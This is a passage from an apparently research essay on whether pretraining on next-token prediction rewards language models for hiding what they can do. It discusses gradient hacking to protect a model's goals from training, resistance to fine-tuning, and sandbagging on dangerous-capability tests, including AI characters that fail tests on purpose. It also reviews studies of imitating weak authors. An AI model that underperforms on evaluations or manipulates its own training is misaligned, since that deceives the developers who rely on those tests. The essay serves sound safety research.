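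*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap. On simple children's stories, small models reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap doesn't measure planning alone, partly because myopic training also keeps a model from being directly trained to develop some basic mechanisms that use two layers of attention, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and looking up what followed it.

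Rofin and colleagues searched Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, for features that affected later predictions more than the immediate one. These features were less useful for forecasting several tokens ahead than features that served the immediate prediction, which Rofin and colleagues take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states held information about more distant tokens when the task required it, but held information mainly about the next token when local grammar was enough.

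Developers can make a model prepare more for future tokens by training it to predict several of them at once. *LightMTP* (2026) found that, at the scale it tested, encoding more about future tokens eventually made next-token predictions worse.

A model can predict one token less accurately because this improves its later predictions, but gradient descent favours this only if it reduces the total loss. Suppose preparing for later tokens raises the loss by 0.02 nats at one token and lowers it by 0.005 nats at each of the next 20. The total loss falls by 0.08 nats, so training encourages the preparation. If it lowered the loss by only 0.0005 nats at each of those 20 tokens, the total would rise by 0.01 nats and training would discourage it.

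A model that has already worked out an answer gains nothing on later tokens by withholding it. In a transformer, the hidden state after the last layer feeds only the prediction at its own position. If the model identifies the salt in the notebook example and then suppresses the answer at that last stage, it incurs the full penalty without improving later predictions. Later predictions could improve if the model never worked out the answer and used its capacity for something else. This might count as mild concealment, since the model could have done better, but it would serve prediction. Attention can't read hidden states from another training sequence, so any gain is limited to the same text and doesn't extend beyond training.

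### Influencing the weight update

The remaining way a model could gain later by underperforming now is through its weights. In gradient hacking, a model influences how training updates its weights in order to protect some feature of itself, such as a goal. *Gradient hacking* traces the idea to a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which suggested that a deceptive model would have an incentive to keep training from changing its goal. If a model could do this, underperforming now might have a lasting benefit. But pretraining uses recorded text, so the model could affect the update only through its internal calculations and outputs.

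In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger considers whether gradient hacking could defeat a test in which developers first fine-tune a model on examples like those in the test. He thinks the model would need complex knowledge of how gradient descent acts on it, because it would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its thinking would affect its performance and then adjust its thinking to control those effects. He expects this to be hard enough that developers can probably trust such tests until models are well beyond human ability. He makes exceptions for systems designed with unusual access to their own weights or to a lasting store of records, and ordinary pretraining provides neither.

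Hubinger's reasoning applies fairly directly to pretraining, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss and also trains on text that the model did not choose. Attempts to construct examples of gradient hacking also support his conclusion, though not conclusively. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* argues that the simplest version cannot succeed against gradient descent. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports on an attempt to build an example by hand, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

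More ordinary problems may matter more in practice. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats gradient hacking as less of a concern than fine-tuning that needs too many examples, or a model that performs better with its own inhuman strategies than by imitating people. Either problem could leave an ability hidden even if the model does nothing to interfere.

### Evidence from tamper resistance

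No one has shown gradient hacking in a real model, so *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) considers indirect evidence from research on tamper resistance, in which developers try to make a model's safeguards survive further training by someone else. A gradient hacker would need similar resistance, because fine-tuning would have to fail to bring out its hidden ability.

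TAR is a training method that searches for weights that resist fine-tuning. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, several hundred steps of fine-tuning can still consistently undo the protection. Either no such weights exist or TAR cannot find them. Developers control the data and the training procedure, and they can intervene on anything inside the model that the model could influence. If they cannot find such weights with these advantages, a model of roughly human ability should find it even harder.

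The post cautions that tamper-resistance methods may be immature, and that developers usually apply them after pretraining, whereas a model with hidden goals might emerge earlier and have longer to entrench them. Its comparison also assumes that the model isn't much more intelligent than the researchers, and it covers only supervised fine-tuning, although developers also use other kinds of training.

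One exception is Deep Ignorance, a method that removes dangerous material from the pretraining text and produces much more persistent resistance. According to the post, filtering data is unlikely to produce a model with hidden goals. A simpler reason the method provides little evidence about concealment is that a model that never learned the material has no latent capability to hide.

Another weakness of the comparison is that TAR has to withstand attackers who choose their own data and settings, while a model trying to survive an elicitation test would have to resist only the procedure its developers used. A model that could predict this procedure might need much narrower resistance. The advantages of TAR's developers probably still outweigh this advantage, but their failure against many attacks is weaker evidence that a model would fail against a single known attack.

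The figure of several hundred steps is also uncertain. TAR's developers reported that its safeguards held even after hundreds of steps, so the result evidently depends on the attack. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) say in *TamperBench* that the field has no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance, and that researchers use different datasets, metrics and attack settings. This makes it hard to tell whether newer methods have made real progress.

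Even a large improvement in resistance to fine-tuning attacks might not matter much in pretraining. Pretraining text covers every subject, so its corrections are less concentrated on the protected behaviour than those of an attack. But a pretraining run of 2.5 million steps is 5,000 times as long as a 500-step attack. The resistance would have to last for the rest of the run, while the same weights kept changing to improve the model's other predictions.

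## Does the loss reward the best answer or the answer the author gave?

A model can also answer badly because the people who wrote its training text did, rather than to gain some later benefit. The prediction loss compares the model's predictions with the recorded text, including its mistakes, so it penalises the model for answering better than those people did.

### When most authors are wrong

Suppose pupils on a homework forum say which of two gases a reaction produces, and a common misconception means that only 30% of them name the right one. If a model gives the right gas a probability of p, its expected loss is

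−0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p).

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.611 nats, when p = 0.3, the frequency with which the author gives the right answer. A model that can work out the right answer and gives it a probability of 0.95 has an expected loss of 2.112 nats. The gradient on the right answer's logit is the model's probability minus the true frequency, 0.95 − 0.3 = +0.65, so training makes the right answer less likely. The table shows the same model's expected loss for authors who are right more or less often.

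| Share of authors who are right | Lowest possible loss (nats) | Loss with 0.95 on the right answer (nats) | Gradient on the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.346 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.935 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.524 | +0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 2.112 | +0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 2.701 | +0.85 |

Even when most authors are right, the confident model can have a higher loss than one that splits its probability evenly between the two gases. This happens if fewer than 78% of authors are right.

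Learning the chemistry can still lower the loss. A model that didn't know which gas was right or which one pupils preferred could do no better than an even split, with a loss of 0.693 nats. Knowing the right answer and how often pupils miss it lowers that to 0.611, a reduction of 0.082 nats per question. Training can therefore favour learning the chemistry while discouraging the model from showing it on this forum. But a model could also reach 0.611 by learning only how often pupils name each gas. It would give the same answers on the forum without having any chemistry knowledge to hide.

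The figure of 30% is an average, and a text usually contains clues about its writer. Suppose a quarter of the pupils are strong and get 90% of such questions right, while the others get 10% right. Together they are right 30% of the time. If a pupil has just answered one question correctly, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the pupil is strong from 0.25 to 0.75, and the best p for the next question is 0.7. After one mistake, that probability drops to about 0.04 and the best p to about 0.13. So a single mistake more than halves the probability that a well-trained model gives to the next right answer, although its ability to answer chemistry questions is unchanged. Pretraining rewards estimating the writer's skill, because a model that estimates this well has a lower loss than one that always uses 0.3.

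### Predicting people and imitating them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than the writers have. He gives the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two primes, then the primes. Someone who writes "8633, 89, 97" only has to multiply, but a model that predicts "89" from "8633" has to factor, which becomes hopeless for large primes. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper records the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also spend hours or days on text that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

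He applies the same reasoning to mistakes. To predict *which* mistakes someone will make, an observer has to know that person in detail. Reproducing those mistakes accurately on stage doesn't make the observer equally error-prone. On this view, a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the wrong gas is imitating a pupil and may be excellent at chemistry.

Critics mostly accept that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but they question how much this tells us about what a model learns. One imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no special ability. A real model has limited computation and will use it where it lowers the loss most. It can do little to predict random mistakes in human text beyond learning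 how often they occur. The most efficient way to predict systematic mistakes may be to repeat the author's faulty reasoning, and a model that did this would be more like the pupil than the actor. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post adds that its title is about what GPTs are, whereas its argument is only about the task they are trained on.

Another researcher asks whether the model does its useful thinking in order to predict what a person will write, or by predicting the thoughts of a person who is reasoning. This question bears more directly on concealment. One way to answer it is to compare two forecasts of how a news story will end. The model makes the first directly, and reaches the second by predicting, step by step, how someone would reason about the story. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

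In the forum example, the first possibility is that the model works out the right gas and then uses it to predict what the pupil will say, so the right answer is present inside the network even while the model writes a wrong one. The second is that the model does chemistry only when it predicts someone doing chemistry, so it may never work out the answer while it imitates a pupil who guesses. The capability is latent in both cases, because a prompt that reads like a textbook would bring it out.

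Such prompts have limits, however. Suppose a model had somehow found a solution to a famous unsolved problem, and a user typed "The solution is:". People who write about unsolved problems usually say that nobody has solved them, so a good predictor would say the same. Adding that the text comes from a textbook of 2050 would help little, because a line like that on today's internet mostly introduces speculation. Sceptics of pretraining conclude that answers get truer as prediction improves, but only until the remaining gains lie in modelling people's errors. The argument does not depend on models having abilities beyond anything in the text, because it also applies to ordinary knowledge that most writers on a subject lack.

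### Bugs, superstitions and false labels

The main experiments on this question date from 2021 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. They are still relevant because those models were trained with the same loss.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public GitHub code, again by next-token prediction. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained high-quality code. Instructing it to write correct code closed only a small part of the gap, and the gap grew with model size. The bugs were common ones, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and the buggy code often ran without errors but gave the wrong result.

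The paper counts a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, would bring the ability out, which is close to what latent capability means here. Codex wrote bugs less often after good code, which shows that it had the ability to write better code. The researchers considered whether the buggy prompts might have confused Codex because they were unusual, but thought this could explain little of the effect, since GitHub is full of code with such bugs. That seems right, and the abundance of such code is also why the loss would favour continuing buggy code with more bugs. Their assumption that Codex could easily learn to recognise the instruction to write correct code is weaker, because they didn't test it.

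*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) points out that larger Codex models did better than smaller ones even after buggy prompts. The gap grew because they improved more after clean prompts. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which models get worse as they get larger, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. They attributed only one of the 11 mainly to imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text. That task tested the rule that "if P then Q" and "not Q" together imply "not P". On several of the winning tasks, the trend reversed in still larger models, so results from one range of sizes don't reliably predict results in the next.

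Common misconceptions are a harder test, because the prompt needn't contain a mistake. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training text, so that the training objective favours it. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

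Some of this follows from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. But larger models were also less truthful in the GPT-Neo/J family, where the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on control questions with nearly the same wording but no misconception, so odd phrasing can't explain the trend.

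TruthfulQA is good evidence that the loss teaches models to repeat what people say, but much weaker evidence that the models had learned the correct answers. Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as truthful, and the best model gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. Changing the prompt affected how often this model was truthful, but had no significant effect on how often it was both true *and* informative. The prompts may have made it more cautious without revealing hidden knowledge.

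Researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has the right answer while it gives the wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and then a new case. In some prompts, every example had the wrong label, with the classes swapped consistently. The researchers then applied the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped computing there.

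Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect, then diverged sharply, in GPT-J usually between layers 13 and 14. Averaged over 14 datasets, this 6-billion-weight model had an accuracy of 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after incorrect ones. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after incorrect examples to 47.7%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 raised it almost as much, to 47.6%, so these heads seem to cause most of the loss that removing the late layers reverses. Removing five heads that copied incorrect labels from the examples cut the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts by 38.9% on average, with almost no effect after correct examples.

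This suggests that the model partly works out the right label and then overrides it, as the actor in Yudkowsky's comparison would. The size of the effect varies a lot, though. For the larger GPT-NeoX, stopping early raised average accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error. It is also debatable which answer is correct when a prompt consistently swaps the labels. A person who saw 40 examples of cheerful sentences labelled "negative" might well conclude that the labels had changed meaning. But random labels, which can't teach a new meaning, still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 percentage points, about half as much as swapped labels did.

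### Playing chess like a weak player

Chess is a cleaner case because a model can learn from game records alone and researchers can measure how well it plays. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million games people played online. The larger one, with 50 million weights, scored about 70% against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program, counting a draw as half a win.

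The training text didn't include the online players' Elo ratings, which measure strength. Karvonen trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to tell whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The classifier was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a classifier on an untrained network. The model had evidently learned to estimate skill because this helped it predict moves, as we would expect from the forum calculation.

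He then started games with 20 random moves. The model's win rate fell to 16.7%. People who open with random-looking moves are usually weak players, and the classifier labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill. To see whether the model was playing below its ability, Karvonen computed the difference between its average internal activity in high-skill and low-skill games and added this difference to its internal activity during play. The win rate rose to 43.2%. In games with a normal opening, the same change raised it only from 69.6% to 72.3%. He suggests that the model was already near its limit there, since the average training game came from players with a rating of about 1690, stronger than the model.

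This is probably the best evidence that pretraining alone can leave a usable ability hidden. The model had no later training, and the researcher taught it no chess between the two measurements. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the model's ability was hidden, because 20 random moves can leave either side in a losing position, from which a 69.6% win rate may be impossible. The classifier also wasn't trained on such strange games, so its 99.4% may overstate how clearly the model recognised a weak player.

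If the training text states the players' strength, a user can ask the model to play at a given strength. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a later model that receives both players' ratings before the first move. Allie has one learned input for weak play and one for strong play, which are mixed according to the rating. A rating of 500 uses only the weak input, 3000 uses only the strong one, and 1750 uses half of each. The Codex paper proposes a similar method for code, in which the training text is labelled by quality and users then ask for high quality. In both cases the prediction loss stays the same, and the label indicates which authors the model should predict.

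### Can text teach sandbagging itself?

Some training text depicts AI systems that hide what they can do. In a story about an AI that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities and fails it on purpose, the text contains the wrong answer, so the loss is low only if the model predicts that answer. If a model later treats a real test as the start of a similar document, it may give a wrong answer there too.

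Suppose that in 5% of the documents where an AI takes a test, it fails deliberately and gets 90% of its answers wrong, while in the rest it gets 90% right. At the first question, the prediction that minimises expected loss gives the right answer a probability of 0.86. That falls to about 0.64 after one wrong answer and about 0.25 after two. When the model takes a test itself, its own answers become part of the context, so two accidental mistakes could lead it to continue as an AI that fails on purpose. Asking each question separately would prevent this. The frequencies are invented, so the calculation shows only that a rare depiction can have a large effect once the context resembles it.

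The text may not even have to show the behaviour. In the experiments on invented chatbots described earlier, models trained on descriptions of Pangolin, without examples of its answers, could answer in German as Pangolin would. A statement that AI systems underperform on safety tests might similarly lead a model to underperform on them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in pretraining text affect how a model behaves when it answers as an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality material. One model received the ordinary text, and another received the text with documents about AI removed. Two others received extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well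 in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. They had generated synthetic documents for about two-thirds of the questions. In further runs, they added the documents only in a final training stage of one billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results when the questions with documents were asked again after later training, with a prompt that calls the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

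| Change to the training text | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, other questions | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

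Documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and the effect extended to questions without matching documents. It persisted after supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations and further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Another round of fine-tuning on harmless tasks didn't undo it.

Documents about misbehaving AI had a less consistent effect. After later training, the model that received them throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary model (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make it easier for later training to target bad behaviour. When the documents came at the end, the increase in misalignment persisted. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could explain some of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%.

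Some of the questions were about sandbagging, but the study didn't measure whether any model sandbagged. A model can choose the option "underperform on the test" by producing one letter, but to actually underperform it must recognise a test, be able to pass it, and give wrong answers. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their scores "reflect propensities rather than execution" and that models of this size lack the abilities that more realistic tests would need.

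Seven ordinary capability benchmarks, run after later training, give a small amount of indirect evidence. The ordinary model averaged 0.49, as did the model given documents about misaligned AI at the end, which chose misaligned actions most often. The models given documents about aligned AI averaged between 0.45 and 0.47. These scores show no sign that the misalignment documents taught a general habit of underperforming. But a sandbagging AI in a story would hold back when it knew that a high score would have consequences, and these benchmarks included no such warning. A direct test would give the models questions they can answer, with and without the warning, and compare the scores.

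### Is imitation a form of concealment?

Concealment, as defined at the start, requires a context that calls for the capability. In pretraining, the obvious standard for what a context calls for is the text itself, and a forum where most pupils are wrong calls for a pupil's answer. A model that assigns the right gas a probability of 0.3 there isn't concealing anything, so the weak form of the argument, that pretraining doesn't reward concealment on the text it scores, still holds.

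The claim that the loss penalises concealing capabilities holds partly by definition, because whenever the loss favours a wrong answer, one can say that the context didn't call for the right one. The substantive part of the claim is that the loss penalises a model for predicting the text less well than it could. This guarantees good performance only where the text's author performed well.

When someone uses the model, their request also helps determine what the context calls for. Codex wrote buggy code even when explicitly prompted for correct code, although it could have produced correct code more often. This is concealment, though nothing suggests that it was deliberate. The chess model is a borderline case, because the record of moves contained no request for strong play and only the researcher was counting wins. TruthfulQA's questions do call for true answers, but without evidence that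 the models knew those answers, their failures may have been due to ignorance.

A base model also conceals its ability when it fails a dangerous-capability test because it is predicting an AI character that would fail on purpose. Whether this is sandbagging depends on whether the character's reasons count or the model's. The character fails because of what a good score would lead to, whereas the model gives the character's answer because similar documents continue that way. Under the narrower sense of the word, the concealment is accidental, though it looks deliberate. The distinction is harder to maintain if later training makes that character the model's usual way of responding, because the character's reasons would then help predict what the model does in situations that no document described.

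The strong claim, that a base model shows every capability wherever the context calls for it, could hold only for contexts that make a competent and willing author likely. A plain request for good work is not enough. To learn what a base model can do, a tester therefore has to write the prompt as such an author would and keep mistakes out of the examples.

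## What happens to capabilities that no training text calls for?

An ability affects the loss only where using it would improve a prediction scored in training. If no training text calls for the ability, the loss is the same whether the model has it, lacks it or suppresses it. When a tester fails to find an ability in a base model, the model may never have acquired it. The model may also have learned the ability's components from separate texts, none of which required combining them. Or the ability may have been improving the model's predictions all along, in a way the test doesn't reveal.

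### Abilities the model never acquired

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that lack medical knowledge but are otherwise normal. They trained transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and used a classifier to mark the medical text. One series of models was trained without the documents marked as medical. A second was trained with the medical tokens left in as context but with their loss masked, so the models were not trained to predict them. A third was trained with a placeholder in place of every medical token.

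They measured the effect by working out how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to do as badly on medical articles as a filtered model. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, it would need about 7,000 times less compute than that model had used. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size. In this kind of training, model size usually grows with the square root of compute, so a factor of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million weights. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 probably comes from extending a trend line, but the effect is clearly very large.

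After further training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse in subjects far from medicine. In free text, one model produced the false statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

We can distinguish an absent ability from a hidden one by how quickly a model relearns it, but not by any of these scores. Rathi and Radford also applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject, to models that had learned medicine. They then fine-tuned all the models on medical articles. The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered ones, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. At 1.8 billion weights, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one. We would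 expect this if RMU hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from learning it.

Loss masking is the closest match to this question, because the masked models had medical text in their input but were never scored on predicting it. They later needed only three times as many tokens as the RMU model to learn medicine. Exposure to medical text had apparently helped, perhaps because medical words were useful for predicting the ordinary words nearby. An unscored ability can therefore arise partly as a by-product of learning to predict other text.

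I think the study is good evidence that a model usually lacks abilities the loss does not train when those abilities depend on specific facts. Nobody can derive the dose of a drug from web pages about history. The study is much weaker evidence about skills built from general components, because those components would remain after any one subject was removed. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier is built to detect medical knowledge, so it could miss text that contributes to medical ability in less obvious ways. They also warn that much larger models might learn from the few examples a filter misses.

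### Combinations that no text tests

Suppose a model has learned to balance chemical equations and to write Roman numerals, but no training text uses Roman numerals in a balanced equation. Let q(x) be the frequency of context x in the training text and ℓ(x) the expected loss there. The gradient on the weights θ is

Σₓ q(x) ∂ℓ(x)/∂θ.

For an equation with Roman numerals, q(x) = 0, so the context contributes nothing to the loss. If some weights affected the model's answers only in such contexts, the gradient would neither strengthen nor weaken them. A mechanism that suppressed the model's ability to solve these equations would not raise the loss, but training would not favour it either.

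Few weights in a real network serve only one context. When training takes a step of size η on an ordinary equation y, the loss on the untested equation x changes by roughly

−η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(y),

where the dot product measures how far the two contexts pull the weights in the same direction. Both equations need the weights that do the balancing, so practice on one will usually help with the other. A suppressor that acted on those shared weights would spoil ordinary equations too, and the loss would correct it. To escape correction, it would have to detect Roman numerals in equations and act only then.

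Most developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a rate of 0.00003 per step, a weight that receives no gradient falls to about 5% of its size after 100,000 steps. An unused suppressor would fade, as would an unused connection between the two skills. Weight decay therefore tends to leave whatever the shared components produce by themselves, whether or not that includes the combined skill. A suppressor can still persist, because useful features may share some of its weights and networks often rescale their internal activity in ways that cancel out the shrinkage.

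Experiments give conflicting results on whether a model can combine component skills without practising the combination. They mostly use reinforcement learning, so they bear on pretraining only by analogy. In *OMEGA* (2025), models reached high accuracy on two mathematical skills separately but almost always failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the component skills made no progress on chained problems unless its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Park, Kaur and Arora found more transfer in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). They trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with expression structures absent from their training, though some structures stayed difficult.

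Models get much better at combining skills when they practise combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights averaged 69% on three-part problems if its training had included two-part ones, and 40% otherwise. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, whereas training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. These gains suggest that a model often lacks a combination that its training never tested, even if it has all the parts. They don't show that the combined ability was latent, since the practice may have taught it.

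### Solutions that base models rarely finish

A long worked solution also combines many steps. Under teacher forcing, the loss doesn't measure whether the model's own steps would reach the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right next step a probability of 0.98 at each of 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the solution. The loss is only 0.02 nats per step, but the model finishes correctly just 13% of the time. It could therefore fail most of the time with almost no penalty, even if it isn't suppressing any capability.

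Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how much ability such failures leave unseen. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

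pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it will almost always fail with one attempt (k = 1), but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (k = 256).

The reward-trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They also found that the base model gave the reward-trained model's solutions a high probability, though they checked this on only two problems.

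A model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. The model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The same pattern appeared in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests, but those comparisons started from models that developers had already fine-tuned.

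Guessing remains a serious problem for the measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem only if at least a fixed share of the attempts succeed, which changes how methods rank. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also requires the reasoning to be valid, as judged by another model. Reward training then beats the base model on several benchmarks, because the base model often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, but it shows no improvement on Minerva.

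*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After reward training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve some other problems that it had solved before. The gains are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and could succeed in the next 256 attempts without any training. The losses fit an explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that training can settle on a common wrong answer before the model has sampled a rare right one.

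Most participants in the dispute about new abilities accept that base models can solve some problems they usually fail, and that matters more here than the dispute itself. The prompts may explain some of the failures. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and the models often produced nonsense, so the context may not have clearly called for a solution. One success in 256 attempts also doesn't meet the earlier definition of a capability, which requires good answers across a representative set of inputs. Showing that the ability is latent requires making the success reliable without teaching the model any mathematics.

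### Getting better answers without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do this by changing only how they sampled answers from the model. If the model gives a whole answer x the probability p(x), their method aims to sample answers in proportion to p(x)⁴, which makes likely answers even more likely.

Sampling from p⁴, where p is the probability of a complete answer, differs from the usual low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's probability separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent weights the openings by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it produces the second 84% of the time. Sampling from p⁴ weights them by 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it produces the first 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the most likely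 complete answer.

Nobody can calculate p⁴ over all possible answers, so the software approximates it. After the model writes part of an answer, the software picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software then keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities, without a grader, and repeats this many times. The table shows accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights.

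| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sampling from p⁴ | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On the mathematical problems, low temperature alone gave two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. Sampling from p⁴ gave 87% of it, but required generating nearly nine times as many tokens. Karan and Du conclude that ordinary sampling leaves much of a base model's ability unused.

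The loss doesn't teach a model to sharpen its answers this way. On a question that 60% of authors get right, raising a well-trained model's probabilities to the fourth power would make the model right 84% of the time, but would increase its expected loss from 0.673 to 0.829 nats. Expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often authors give each answer, which is also why the loss rewards imitating weak authors.

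Later work found smaller gains. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base. It recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. On 60 AIME problems, it did no better than always choosing the model's most likely token, and more of its answers ran on without reaching a conclusion. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that these samplers never get close to p⁴ and work as a search for likely answers. A method that targets p⁴ more faithfully gave only modest gains, and choosing the best of several answers did as well or better. These findings undermine the explanation for the improvement more than the improvement itself, because a search guided by the base model's probabilities still shows something the base model had learned.

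Zhang and colleagues also found an intervention that takes much less compute. Their reward-trained model began its answers with "Alright". When they forced the base model to start with that word, its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model probably already had this part of the ability. The effect is fragile, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. The base model's score also varied by about two points between runs.

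Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but substituted the reward-trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. The substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90% of the gain. When the base model used its own preferred token at those places, after the same opening word, it scored 14.7%, which recovered about half the gain. The other half came from the reward-trained model's choices, and it is unclear whether reinforcement learning taught that model to make them or brought out something the base model could already do. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that reinforcement learning creates reasoning unavailable to the base model.

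These experiments count against the strong form of the argument, which says that a base model shows every capability wherever the context calls for it. Some ability stays latent in ordinary use, at least on mathematical problems. But nothing suggests that the models were suppressing it. Accumulated small errors, unclear prompts and faithful imitation of varied authors are enough to explain the shortfall.

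### Abilities that help prediction but escape the tester

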